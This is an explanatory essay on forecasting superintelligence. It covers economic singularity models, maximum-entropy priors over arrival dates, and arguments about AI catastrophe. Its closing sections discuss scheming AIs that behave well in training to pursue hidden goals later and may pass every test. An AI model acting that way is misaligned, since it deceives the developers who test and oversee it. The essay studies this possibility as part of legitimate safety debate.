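*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) questioned the data behind the claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the start of farming. The economist Michael Kremer made that case in 1993, but as far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thought the archaeological evidence was at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration, and that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fitted the record at least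 as well.

An error in a single population estimate can make slowing growth look like accelerating growth. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these estimates, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth sped up. If the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, the doubling times were about 1,670 and 2,040 years, so growth slowed.

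In a reply to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too noisy to use, but he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for acceleration. Growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and a series of separate exponentials needs more adjustable parameters to fit the same history. Roodman replied to Garfinkel that strict proportionality (b = 1) didn't matter, because any b above zero leads to a blow-up. He was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, but noted that this doesn't rule out a singularity. If Hanson's pattern continued past the next growth mode, the one after it could arrive within days, with the economy doubling every few seconds. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, still judged the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

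In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that a singularity was approaching. He argued that the main question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, firms will spend more and more on computing as it gets cheaper, and growth will accelerate. If it doesn't, the inputs that improve slowly will hold output back. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the paper, explains that such acceleration should raise productivity growth and push the share of income that goes to owners of capital toward 100 percent, but that productivity growth was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. By one commenter's count, five of his seven tests for a singularity failed and the other two put it more than a century away.

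These tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way when Nordhaus wrote, but they may give little warning of a future one. Suppose computers account for 1 percent of all income, and that income doubles every two years relative to all other income. It would reach half of the total after about 13 years, but an economist who checked the figures at the start would see almost no sign of the change. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before companies began using large language models widely.

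The physicist Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, to milestones from the origin of life to the internet. Kurzweil also used these milestones, as evidence of acceleration. On Modis's fit, change was at about its fastest around the end of the twentieth century, and later milestones should come further and further apart.

The early part of a logistic curve provides very little information about its ceiling. If a quantity y has a ceiling L, its growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where k is the rate at the start. When y is 50, the growth rate is 95 percent of k with a ceiling of 1,000 and 99.5 percent of k with a ceiling of 10,000. Noisy data could not separate the two. Modis's forecast therefore depends on whether he identified the midpoint correctly. The milestones are also weak evidence for any curve, because people remember recent events better and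 may list too many of them, which alone would make change appear to accelerate.

### Recent models of growth and AI

Recent work suggests that the usual default is too fast even without a slowdown like the one Modis predicted. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found strong evidence that productivity, the amount an economy produces from given inputs, follows an additive model, rising by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. If an index of productivity stands at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2 percent now but only 1 percent in 50 years, when it reaches 200. They also found that professional forecasts agree better with the additive model.

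Even this model has breaks. In an earlier version of *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that the yearly gain itself had increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. A forecaster who adopts the additive model would expect percentage growth to slow most of the time, with a rare jump to larger gains. She would have only two intervals between jumps, of 180 and 100 years, from which to guess when the next one will come.

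All these models extrapolate from past growth without including a cause for the next change, whereas models of AI start from one. Richer people no longer have larger families, so more output no longer leads to more workers. If AI could do the work of people, output could pay for more workers again, in the form of machines, and b might rise well above zero.

Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, represents this possibility in three linked parts. In the first, investment in chips and research increases the computing power available to AI. In the second, computing power determines what share of economic tasks AI can do. The third is a growth model in which automation raises output, and people decide how much of that output to consume and how much to invest in further automation. Epoch also made an interactive version that lets users change the assumptions and see how growth responds.

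How much automation raises output depends largely on the tasks that remain. Suppose every product requires all tasks in fixed proportions, and people move to the tasks machines cannot yet do. If machines take over 90 percent of the work, output can rise at most tenfold, because people still have to do the remaining tenth. At 99 percent it can rise a hundredfold, and at 100 percent human labour no longer limits it. If automation went from 90 to 99 percent in ten years, output could grow by about 26 percent a year over that decade. If automation stopped at 90 percent, that further growth would not happen. Output can rise more at each stage if the proportions are not fixed and firms can make do with less of the remaining work.

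Nordhaus considered this same question of substitution decisive, and nobody can answer it from the history of farming or industry. GATE also assumes that enough computing power will eventually let AI do all the tasks, which largely settles whether growth can escape the limit set by human labour. Its results then depend on how much computing power that takes and how quickly people can build the chips, factories and power stations. A forecaster who doubts that computing power is enough, perhaps because some jobs require customers to trust a person, can cap the share of tasks AI can do and get much more ordinary growth over the century.

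## Maximum entropy: how it sets a default, and what it says about dates

A forecaster who trusts none of these growth models still needs a default forecast. The best-known rule for making one, maximum entropy, comes from physics. The forecaster lists what she knows, then picks the most spread-out probability distribution that agrees with the list.

### Entropy and Jaynes's rule

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

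H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here −log₂ pᵢ is the surprise, in bits, at seeing outcome i, so entropy is the average surprise. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because heads is not very surprising and tails is rare. A fair die has log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If the die shows a six half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, its entropy falls to 2.16 bits. For any fixed list of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

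The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned this measure into a rule in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, he showed that the entropy physicists used for heat and the entropy Claude Shannon had defined for messages follow from the same logic. He then proposed that anyone with partial knowledge should choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what they know, and described this choice as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". According to American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* (2004), he considered the most uncertain distribution best because it does not imply more than you know.

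Suppose a forecaster knows only that a die averages 4.5 over many rolls, where a fair die averages 3.5. The highest-entropy distribution with that average gives the faces from one to six probabilities of 5, 8, 11, 17, 24 and 35 percent, so each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it. Its entropy is 2.33 bits. A distribution split equally between fours and fives has the same average but an entropy of just 1 bit, and assuming it would rule out a six, which she has no reason to do.

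Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, gives the general formula:

p(x) = e^(λf(x)) / Z

Here f(x) is the quantity whose average she knows, λ is the number that makes the distribution's average match the known one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Each additional average she knows adds a term to the exponent. For the die, f(x) is the number on the face and e^λ is 1.45.

A forecaster using maximum entropy can use only what Jaynes called testable information. Information is testable if, for any proposed probability distribution, she can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. The average of a die's rolls is testable. Jaynes's example of information too vague to use is that a man called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100. A rumour that researchers at an AI company seem nervous is also too vague, though it might well be worth knowing.

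Jaynes also connected his rule with observed frequencies. In repeated trials, the distribution with the highest entropy matches the frequencies that can arise in the most ways. Ten coin tosses can give five heads in 252 ways, but nine heads in only ten. If an experiment gives different frequencies, the experimenter has probably missed some constraint, and Jaynes thought the rule was most useful in those cases. But superintelligence can arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can compare a distribution over its date with observed frequencies. In the 1957 paper, he held that the rule gives the best estimates available from the given information, whether or not experiments agree with them, so a forecaster can use that information honestly and still be badly wrong.

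### From a fact to a curve

What the rule implies about a date depends on which fact she starts with.

If a forecaster knows only that the event will come between 1 and 100 years from now, she has no average to match, so every year gets the same probability. This is the uniform distribution, and its median is about 50 years.

If she knows only that the average wait is 30 years, with no upper limit, the formula gives probabilities that shrink steadily with time. Making them add up to one and average 30 leaves a single curve, the exponential distribution:

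p(t) = (1/30) e^(−t/30)

Half of the probability lies before 20.8 years (30 × ln 2). This median is earlier than the average because a few very long waits pull the average up. Under this curve the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet, stays at 3.3 percent. The constant rate follows from the rule, not from an assumption she made, because an average alone gives no reason for the rate to rise or fall.

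If she knows both the average and the variance, which measures how spread out the outcomes are, she gets the bell-shaped normal distribution. With an average of 30 years and a standard deviation of 10, the event has about a two-thirds chance of coming between 20 and 40 years from now. But the normal curve extends without limit in both directions. With a standard deviation of 20, it gives a 7 percent chance that the event has already happened. She would have to add that it hasn't, which cuts the curve off at today and changes its shape.

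A forecaster has to assume an average wait for superintelligence, because nobody has measured it the way physicists measure the average lifetime of a radioactive atom. If she assumes 30 years, that assumption determines most of her forecast before she applies the maximum entropy rule.

Jaynes also warned that the rule gives reliable predictions only for quantities whose distribution is sharply peaked. It works for gases because the molecules can be arranged in so many ways that the quantities of interest typically vary by only about one part in a trillion. The exponential curve for a date has an average of 30 years and a standard deviation just as large, so the rule's success with gases is weak evidence that it can predict dates.

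### Cubes, dates and the base measure

The most spread-out distribution for a die gives each face a probability of one sixth, but this depends on choosing to count each face as a separate outcome. Someone who listed the outcomes as "six" and "not six" would give each a probability of one half. Both assignments follow the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to distinguish get equal probability.

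The faces of a die make one division seem natural, but a continuous quantity has no faces. The definition of entropy therefore needs a base measure m(x), the prior weighting against which to judge "spread out":

H = −∫ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/m(x)) dx

When the forecaster has no other facts and m(x) adds up to one, the distribution with the highest entropy is m(x) itself. When she does have other facts, it is the distribution that fits them while departing as little as possible from m(x). So the rule amounts to "depart least from your prior", and it can't supply that prior. Jaynes acknowledged that his results for continuous quantities change when one describes the same problem with a different variable, and that choosing the variable requires a further principle.

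An example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), quoted in Reiff's *The Cube Factory Paradox* (2025), shows how much this matters. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. How likely is it that the next one has a side of 1 centimetre or less? Schwarz's *Simplicity and indifference* sets out two answers. The probability could be 1/2, because 1 centimetre is half of the range of sides. It could also be 1/8, because the volumes run from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres and a cube with a side of 1 centimetre has a volume of 1. Spreading the probability evenly over the area of a face gives a third answer, 1/4, from the same information about the cubes.

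Dates have the same problem. A forecaster who is sure that an event will come between 1 and 100 years from now can give each year the same weight. She can also give each order of magnitude the same weight, so that the years from 1 to 10 together count as much as those from 10 to 100. Or, if a fixed amount of research remains and she knows only that people will complete between 1 and 100 percent of it a year, she can give every speed in that range the same weight. The last row of the table shows the exponential curve for comparison.

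| What she spreads evenly, or knows | Median wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year equal, 1 to 100 | 50.5 years | 9% | 51% |
| Each order of magnitude equal, 1 to 100 | 10 years | 50% | 15% |
| Each speed equal, 1% to 100% a year | 2 years | 91% | 1% |
| An average wait of 30 years, no upper limit | 20.8 years | 28% | 19% |

These differences are very large for someone deciding whether to start a ten-year project, and they come entirely from the base measure or the assumed average.

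The limits of the range also affect the median, by an amount that depends on the base measure. If she moves the earliest date from one year to one month, the median stays at about 50 years with equal weight per year, but falls from 10 years to 2.9 with equal weight per order of magnitude. If she instead moves the latest date from 100 years to 1,000, the medians rise to about 500 and 32 years, respectively.

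She has to choose a latest date if she wants a uniform distribution. Without one, giving every year the same nonzero probability would make the total exceed one after enough years, and giving every year a probability of zero would leave the total at zero. Entropy would have no maximum either, because each doubling of the range would add another bit. Equal weight per order of magnitude also requires a latest date, since an unbounded future contains infinitely many orders of magnitude.

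Knowing the median wouldn't give her a maximum-entropy distribution. If the median is 30 years, half of her probability must lie after that, and she can always raise the entropy by spreading that half over a longer period. Knowing the average would prevent this, because spreading probability over much later dates would raise the average. Similarly, Jaynes gave "at least a 90-percent probability" that a quantity exceeds 10 as an example of a testable statement that might not lead to a unique distribution.

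A forecaster has to choose an end date on other grounds. Suppose she chooses the end of the Sun's life, roughly five billion years from now. If she gives every year until then equal weight, the chance that superintelligence arrives in the next century is about one in 50 million. If she gives equal weight to each order of magnitude instead, starting at one year, the chance is about 21 percent. Few people would accept the first figure given the evidence so far, which suggests that people aren't indifferent between all those years.

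### Jaynes's reply from symmetry

Jaynes also proposed a symmetry principle, which says that a person who has the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. So if a change turns one problem into another without altering what the person knows, it must leave their probability distribution unchanged.

For example, someone who doesn't know the order of a pack of cards before it is shuffled would have the same information if a friend had secretly swapped the ace of spades with the two of hearts. The same is true of every other rearrangement, so none of them should change the probabilities that person assigns. Only the distribution that gives every order the same probability meets this condition.

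*The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) applied this to a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the late 1880s, and that teachers had since used to discredit the principle of indifference. A long straw falls at random across a circle, and the problem is to find the probability that the part inside the circle is longer than a side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in it. This happens when the straw passes within half a radius of the centre.

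If the straw is equally likely to lie at any distance from the centre, the answer is 1/2. If the midpoint of the part of the straw inside the circle is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle, the answer is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. If the two points where the straw crosses the rim are equally likely to be anywhere around it, the answer is 1/3, because the second point must fall in the third of the rim opposite the first.

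Jaynes pointed out that Bertrand had not specified the circle's size or position, so if the puzzle has a definite answer, it must be the same for a slightly smaller circle or one moved a little to the side. If the points where straws crossed the rim were spread evenly around one circle, they would not be spread evenly around a smaller circle inside it, which eliminates 1/3. Straws whose midpoints were spread evenly over one circle would not have evenly spread midpoints in a neighbouring one, which eliminates 1/4 and leaves only 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood over a circle five inches across and tossed broom straws at it. In 128 successful tosses, the lengths of straw inside the circle matched his prediction very closely, though he admitted that the result would be more convincing if other people reported it.

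He concluded that indifference between events is dangerous, because people's intuitions about which events are "equally possible" conflict. It is safer to apply indifference to problems, because what a problem leaves unspecified doesn't depend on intuition.

Drory (2015) disputes that this settles even Bertrand's puzzle. He argues that the same symmetries can be applied in different ways, depending on how one imagines the line was produced, and that they can yield each of the three classical answers. He also describes a simple experiment in which symmetry leads to a different result from Jaynes's. For example, spinning a pointer at the centre of the circle twice and joining the two points on the rim where it stops gives a probability of 1/3, whatever the circle's size or position. The broom straws show that Jaynes was right about straws tossed from a standing position, but not whether "at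 random" has a meaning when no physical process is specified.

Jaynes found a case he could not solve. Suppose a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine. How likely is it to be at least three-quarters wine? The answer is 1/2 if every share of wine from 50 to 100 percent is equally likely, but 1/3 if every ratio of water to wine from zero to one is equally likely. He suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the symmetries at once.

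Dates are much more like wine than like cards, because no symmetry justifies giving every year equal weight. Swapping two cards before a shuffle makes no difference to a player, but the years 2030 and 2900 are not interchangeable. Superintelligence can first arrive in 2900 only if it has failed to arrive in every earlier year, and today's chips, money and researchers bear far more directly on 2030.

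The symmetry argument for equal weight per order of magnitude is stronger, but it requires a forecaster to have no idea whether a process takes days or millennia. Changing her unit of time would then leave her information unchanged. Anyone forecasting AI knows roughly how long people need to train as engineers and build a factory, so the argument doesn't apply. Even if it did, the symmetry would cover every scale from zero to infinity, and the weights again could not add up to one.

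A forecaster might instead believe that a year without the event doesn't change the chance that it happens in the next. This is reasonable for large meteorite strikes, but it is a poor description of a technology that people improve every year. The belief implies a constant hazard rate, and so an exponential distribution over dates. It doesn't fix the rate, which she would have to get elsewhere, perhaps from a rule-of-succession prior based on the number of years without the event.

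### Should self-doubt push a date later?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote an imaginary dialogue about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. He was criticising forecasts based on comparisons with the brain, including a report for Open Philanthropy that gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*. One character, Humbali, uses entropy to argue that Yudkowsky's own dates are too early.

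Yudkowsky expects AGI well before 2050. Someone who expects it sooner puts more probability on each of the coming years, so his distribution has lower entropy. Humbali concludes that, to the extent Yudkowsky might be wrong, he should move towards maximum entropy, and so towards a later date. Yudkowsky invited his readers to find the mistake in this argument before he gave his own answer.

He answered that the argument proves too much. Humans have existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about as long again. By Humbali's standard, this forecast is far humbler than one for 2050. But it implies a probability of around 99 percent that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, and even Humbali admits that this claim is overconfident.

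A shorter range has the same defect. Spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over each of the next 10,000 years gives an entropy of 13.3 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for an even spread over the next 100. Yet the longer spread implies a 99 percent chance that AGI will not arrive in the next hundred years, and hardly anyone would call that a modest forecast.

Humbali then retreats to claiming that a median of about 30 years, with the probability spread over the next century, is the most uncertain view anyone could reasonably hold. He argues that a later median would mean betting that AGI won't come within 30 years, and an earlier one would mean betting that it will. A probability of one half does have the highest entropy for the yes-or-no question of whether AGI will arrive within 30 years, but the same reasoning gives a median of ten years if the question is about ten years, and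 200 if it is about 200. Humbali has picked the question that fits the answer he already had. He calls that answer the base rate and expects everyone else to move towards it, while Yudkowsky regards it as one more guess. Yudkowsky adds that Open Philanthropy had not argued this way, and that he invented Humbali partly because someone he met had done so.

The argument has a further problem. Even if one accepts Humbali's base measure of equal weight per year, a forecast with more entropy can have a much earlier median. A forecaster might ordinarily give equal weight to each order of magnitude from 1 to 100 years, with a median of 10. A study of electricity supply then convinces her that AGI is impossible for 40 years, so she spreads her probability evenly between 40 and 80 years. Her median is now 60 years, and her entropy is 5.3 bits. When she finds an arithmetic error that ruins the study,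 she returns to her earlier view, so her entropy rises to 5.5 bits and her median falls back to 10 years.

She responded to doubt there as one ordinarily should. If she finds that an argument has failed, she should return to the forecast she would have made without it, which may give an earlier or later date. If she has found no mistake and only remembers that she could be wrong, she may not need to change anything, because a good distribution already includes that possibility.

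Returning to a prior can also make someone more certain. In 2011, physicists reported that neutrinos seemed to have travelled slightly faster than light. Anyone who believed them had to become less sure that nothing can travel faster than light. The cause turned out to be faulty equipment, including a loose cable, and people who learned of the mistake could be as confident in the law as before.

This is one reason to use simplicity rather than entropy as the default. A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses that take less information to state, typically halving the weight for each additional bit. Giving every possible history the same probability makes learning impossible. Twenty coin tosses can come out in about a million ways. If a forecaster gives each sequence the same probability and then sees nineteen heads in a row, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and one in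 tails, so she still gives heads a probability of one half on the last toss. With a simplicity prior, she would have begun to suspect a two-headed coin well before the nineteenth toss.

But she can't get a date from simplicity either, because "the present trend continues" and "AI stays below human level" are both short hypotheses. Their lengths also depend on the language she states them in, and choosing a language is much like choosing a base measure.

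Humbali's argument is much stronger without the appeal to entropy. Someone who expects AGI in ten years has usually reached that date through several steps of reasoning, and people tend to trust such reasoning too much. Suppose she thinks her reasoning is 70 percent likely to be sound, and that without it her median would be 40 years. If both views are exponential distributions, combining them gives a median of about 14 years, which is later than her original estimate, as Humbali said it should be. A colleague with the same doubt and the same 40-year fallback, but whose reasoning gave a median of 100 years, would move to about 75. Both estimates move towards what each person would otherwise believe, so Humbali still has to show that a sensible person without a detailed theory would expect a late date. Thousands of years without AGI are some evidence for that, though researchers were trying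 to build it for only a few decades of that time.

Evidence about the direction of past mistakes is even better. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky says he moves his dates a little later because events have usually taken longer than he guessed. He thinks it is much easier to worry that one might be wrong than to see in which direction.

When a forecaster doesn't know whether her estimate is too early or too late, it may help to measure her error as a factor rather than in years. Suppose her median is ten years, and she thinks the true wait has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of that, between 5 and 20 years. She then widens the range to a factor of five, between 2 and 50 years. If her forecast is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her median stays at ten years, but her average wait rises from about 13 years to 37. Humbali could fairly cite the longer average in his favour.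 But the chance that AGI arrives within two years also rises, from 1 percent to 16 percent. Yudkowsky advises people without special knowledge of the timing to adopt a policy that doesn't depend on more than two years' warning, and the wider forecast gives them more reason to follow that advice.

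## Maximum entropy applied to what the world will be like

Someone forecasting a date can spread probability over the calendar. There is no such scale for what the world will be like after superintelligence arrives, so a forecaster first has to decide what counts as one possibility.

In his 1998 comments, Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He called an event predictable if people consider some of its possible outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. In a fully unpredictable future, every possibility would therefore be equally probable. Someone who applies maximum entropy knowing only the list of possibilities would also give each one the same probability.

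### One future, several lists

If a forecaster wants the probability that anyone will be alive a century after superintelligence arrives, the answer depends on which list of outcomes she spreads her probability over.

| What she treats as equally likely | Chance that anyone survives |
|---|---|
| People survive, or they die out | 50% |
| People fare well, fare badly, or die out | 67% |
| Each number of survivors from zero to ten billion | over 99.99% |
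| Each arrangement of the atoms on Earth | almost zero |

The chance that people fare well also changes. It is one third on the second list, but one half if she distinguishes only between faring well and not faring well.

The last row is so low because very few arrangements of matter form a living body. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. Suppose, generously, that each atom had an even chance of landing somewhere a living body could use it. The chance of all of them doing so would be one in a number with about 2 × 10²⁷ digits.

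But the same count of atomic arrangements makes today's world practically impossible, as well as any other world with trees, machines or a superintelligence. Atoms do not rearrange themselves at random, so the count is a poor guide to what happens to them. Counting survivors works no better, because it gives a world with exactly 4,812 people the same probability as a world with none, although many disasters that killed nearly everyone would go on to kill the rest.

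### Ignorance as a reason to expect disaster

Even so, some writers have drawn confident conclusions from how little anyone knows. The most alarming is that people will almost certainly die, because good outcomes are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* traces this idea through Yudkowsky's work.

In 2008, Yudkowsky considered all the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim about every such mind has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim about at least one of them has as many chances to be true. This makes it plausible that minds with terrible goals could exist, but it isn't a reason to think anyone is likely to build one. In 2013 he went further and wrote that a superintelligence with randomly generated goals "would not do anything we see as worthwhile with the galaxy". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*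 (2025), he and Nate Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky thought existing techniques could not be expected to meet even a lenient target, a powerful AI that is not almost certain to kill literally everyone. He wrote that he was not asking for certainty, or for an AI that shares human values exactly. Because his claim is about the techniques as well as the number of possible goals, it does not rest on ignorance alone.

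Adele Lopez's unfinished draft, *AGI: The Depth of Our Uncertainty*, aims to show more directly that people's ignorance about AGI implies "near-certain doom", given how much effort currently goes into making AI capable and how much into making it safe. She starts from physics, where entropy limits how much useful work an engine can do. If the molecules in a hot object mostly vibrate along one axis, someone can build a device that extracts more work than an ordinary heat engine could, but only if she knows about the vibration. Lopez suggests that any process that steers the world towards a particular result depends on knowledge in the same way.

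The draft breaks off before it applies this to AI, and one of its own examples points to a difficulty. A gas heater warms a room even when nobody is there to think about gas, because the knowledge that makes it work is built into the heater and its pipes. Similarly, a gardener can grow apples without knowing how an apple's cells arrange themselves. So an engineer's ignorance of what happens inside an AI is a reason to worry, but it doesn't make the result random.

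### Ignorance as a reason for even odds

If nobody knows anything about the outcome, one might instead say that disaster is as likely as not. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", which uses two invented words.

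As with dates, the answer depends on which question the forecaster gives even odds. A forecaster who claims total uncertainty about whether people will end up living mainly on Earth, mainly in space, or nowhere can't consistently give each outcome a probability of 50 percent, because the three would add up to 150 percent.

Alexander does not apply the rule to AI. After much thought, he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent. He thinks anyone whose estimate differs from 50 percent has to give a specific argument for it and can't appeal only to uncertainty.

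### Ignorance as a reason not to worry

Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had drawn a much calmer conclusion. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, an essay first published on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2023) argued that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI and thought every specific scenario was pretty unlikely. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that society should "take the plunge". Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, described the post as a call for humility about predictions.

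Alexander accused Cowen of what he called the safe uncertainty fallacy, which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He then considered three possible better arguments in Cowen's post.

Perhaps Cowen meant that things rarely wipe out humanity, so people should assume that low base rate unless they have strong evidence against it. Alexander asked readers to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. No base rate covers this case, and for AI, people can pick whichever base rate they like. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But by Alexander's count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a rate near 100 percent.

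One could instead count extinction as one possibility among a hundred and give it a 1 percent chance. The aliens might be missionaries, or want to buy uranium, or have died long ago. Alexander objected that these stories are neither equally likely nor equally specific, and that he could lower the estimate by inventing more of them. A list can also contain many versions of the same disaster. If each of a hundred scenarios has a 1 percent chance and everyone dies in thirty of them, the chance of extinction is 30 percent.

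The last interpretation was that nobody should believe in a danger without proof. Alexander compared this with the reasoning of doctors who told people to relax early in the coronavirus pandemic because no study had shown that the virus spread between humans, even though no study had shown that it didn't.

Cowen's essay contains a better argument than these, which concerns choices more than probabilities. He anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that we can't stay on the ground, because decades of American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway. If every available option is dangerous, the danger of one is not enough to rule it out. But suppose AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and holding AI back carries a 2 percent risk from wars and epidemics. Cowen has shown that the second risk is above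 zero, but he needs it to be comparable with the first. A radical agnostic can't compare the two risks. Cowen himself made several such judgments, including that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad.

He also pointed out that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that works, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they continue. A forecaster therefore has reason to distrust the number of bad outcomes on her list, though she can't work out from this how far to correct it.

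### Counting trained networks

A counting argument is an inference that a kind of outcome is unlikely because few of the possible outcomes are of that kind. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith used one in a report on scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer can score well in training with almost any long-term goal, while an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do so. More of the possible goals that lead to high scores therefore belong to schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one.

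Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary neural networks. Their example was a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that answer all 992 problems correctly has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give arbitrary answers to the other problems. If training picked among them at random, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting a given new problem right, but networks trained this way do learn to solve new problems.

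Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Many had internal settings close to those of a network that was trained normally and scored 98.5 percent on new data. So ordinary training finds good networks even when bad ones are nearby.

Belrose and Pope concluded that we should assign a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less to scheming emerging spontaneously. Their example supports only the weaker conclusion that the number of possible functions is a bad guide to what training produces. Rejecting one argument for scheming does not make scheming improbable, unless that argument was the only support for it.

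Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be "lots of ways" to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admitted that this version was not especially principled. Belrose and Pope answered that there also seem to be lots of ways to end up with a network that memorises its training data.

### Counting settings instead of functions

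The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the settings of a network, not the functions it can compute. Training adjusts the settings, and many different combinations of them can produce the same function. Suppose a network has ten settings, each either 0 or 1, which gives 1,024 possible networks. If a simple function needs only three settings to have particular values, the other seven can be anything, so 128 networks compute it. Only one network computes a more complex function that needs all ten. A network picked at random is therefore 128 times as likely to compute the simple function as the complex one.

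This way of counting implies that networks should often generalise, because a rule for addition is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. Belrose and Pope anticipated an appeal to simplicity and parodied that too, arguing that a network could also be simple if it memorised its training data and gave the same answer to every other problem. But that network would still have to store 992 separate answers, about 14,000 bits in all, whereas a short program can add any two numbers. They also object that "simple" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a language, which is harder to answer.

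Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, developed Hubinger's point in a discussion of the essay after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. He argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, and that neither implies that networks fail to generalise. A reviewer who had given the essay +9 lowered the score to +1 after reading his argument.

Byrnes still thought that counting arguments are evidence against an AI having the goals its developers intended. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so those answers do not reveal the goal. He accepted that deception takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it. He also accepted that if this kind of scheming is unlikely for other reasons, counting arguments are negligible evidence of disaster. So he disagrees with Belrose and Pope mainly about whether powerful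 AIs will have goals that are separate from their behaviour.

Belrose and Pope think they will not. In their view, a goal is a convenient summary of how a system behaves, so training that shapes the behaviour also shapes the goal. They describe a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through more plans, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, but it would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is a reasonable account of how such a planner would fail, but it is less reassuring about systems that companies build to pursue long-term goals in many situations.

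### What selection is worth

The people who build AI keep systems that behave acceptably and change or discard the rest, so they are not picking minds at random. A forecaster can add this fact as a constraint and check how much it changes her distribution.

Let g be the share of possible AIs with acceptable goals, by whatever base measure she has chosen. Suppose every acceptable AI passes the builders' tests, and a fraction q of the unacceptable ones pass too. The chance that an AI that has passed is acceptable is

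g / (g + (1 − g)q)

| Acceptable share before testing | If every bad AI passes | If 1 in 100 passes | If 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

If the tests are strict enough, a forecaster can start from a very pessimistic count and still end up confident. But running more tests may not make them stricter. If 1 percent of the bad AIs are schemers that recognise and pass every test, then q, the share of bad AIs that pass, can't fall below 1 in 100. Byrnes's argument puts a powerful AI in the first column of results. Belrose and Pope's account of goals implies that q is far below 1 in 10,000.

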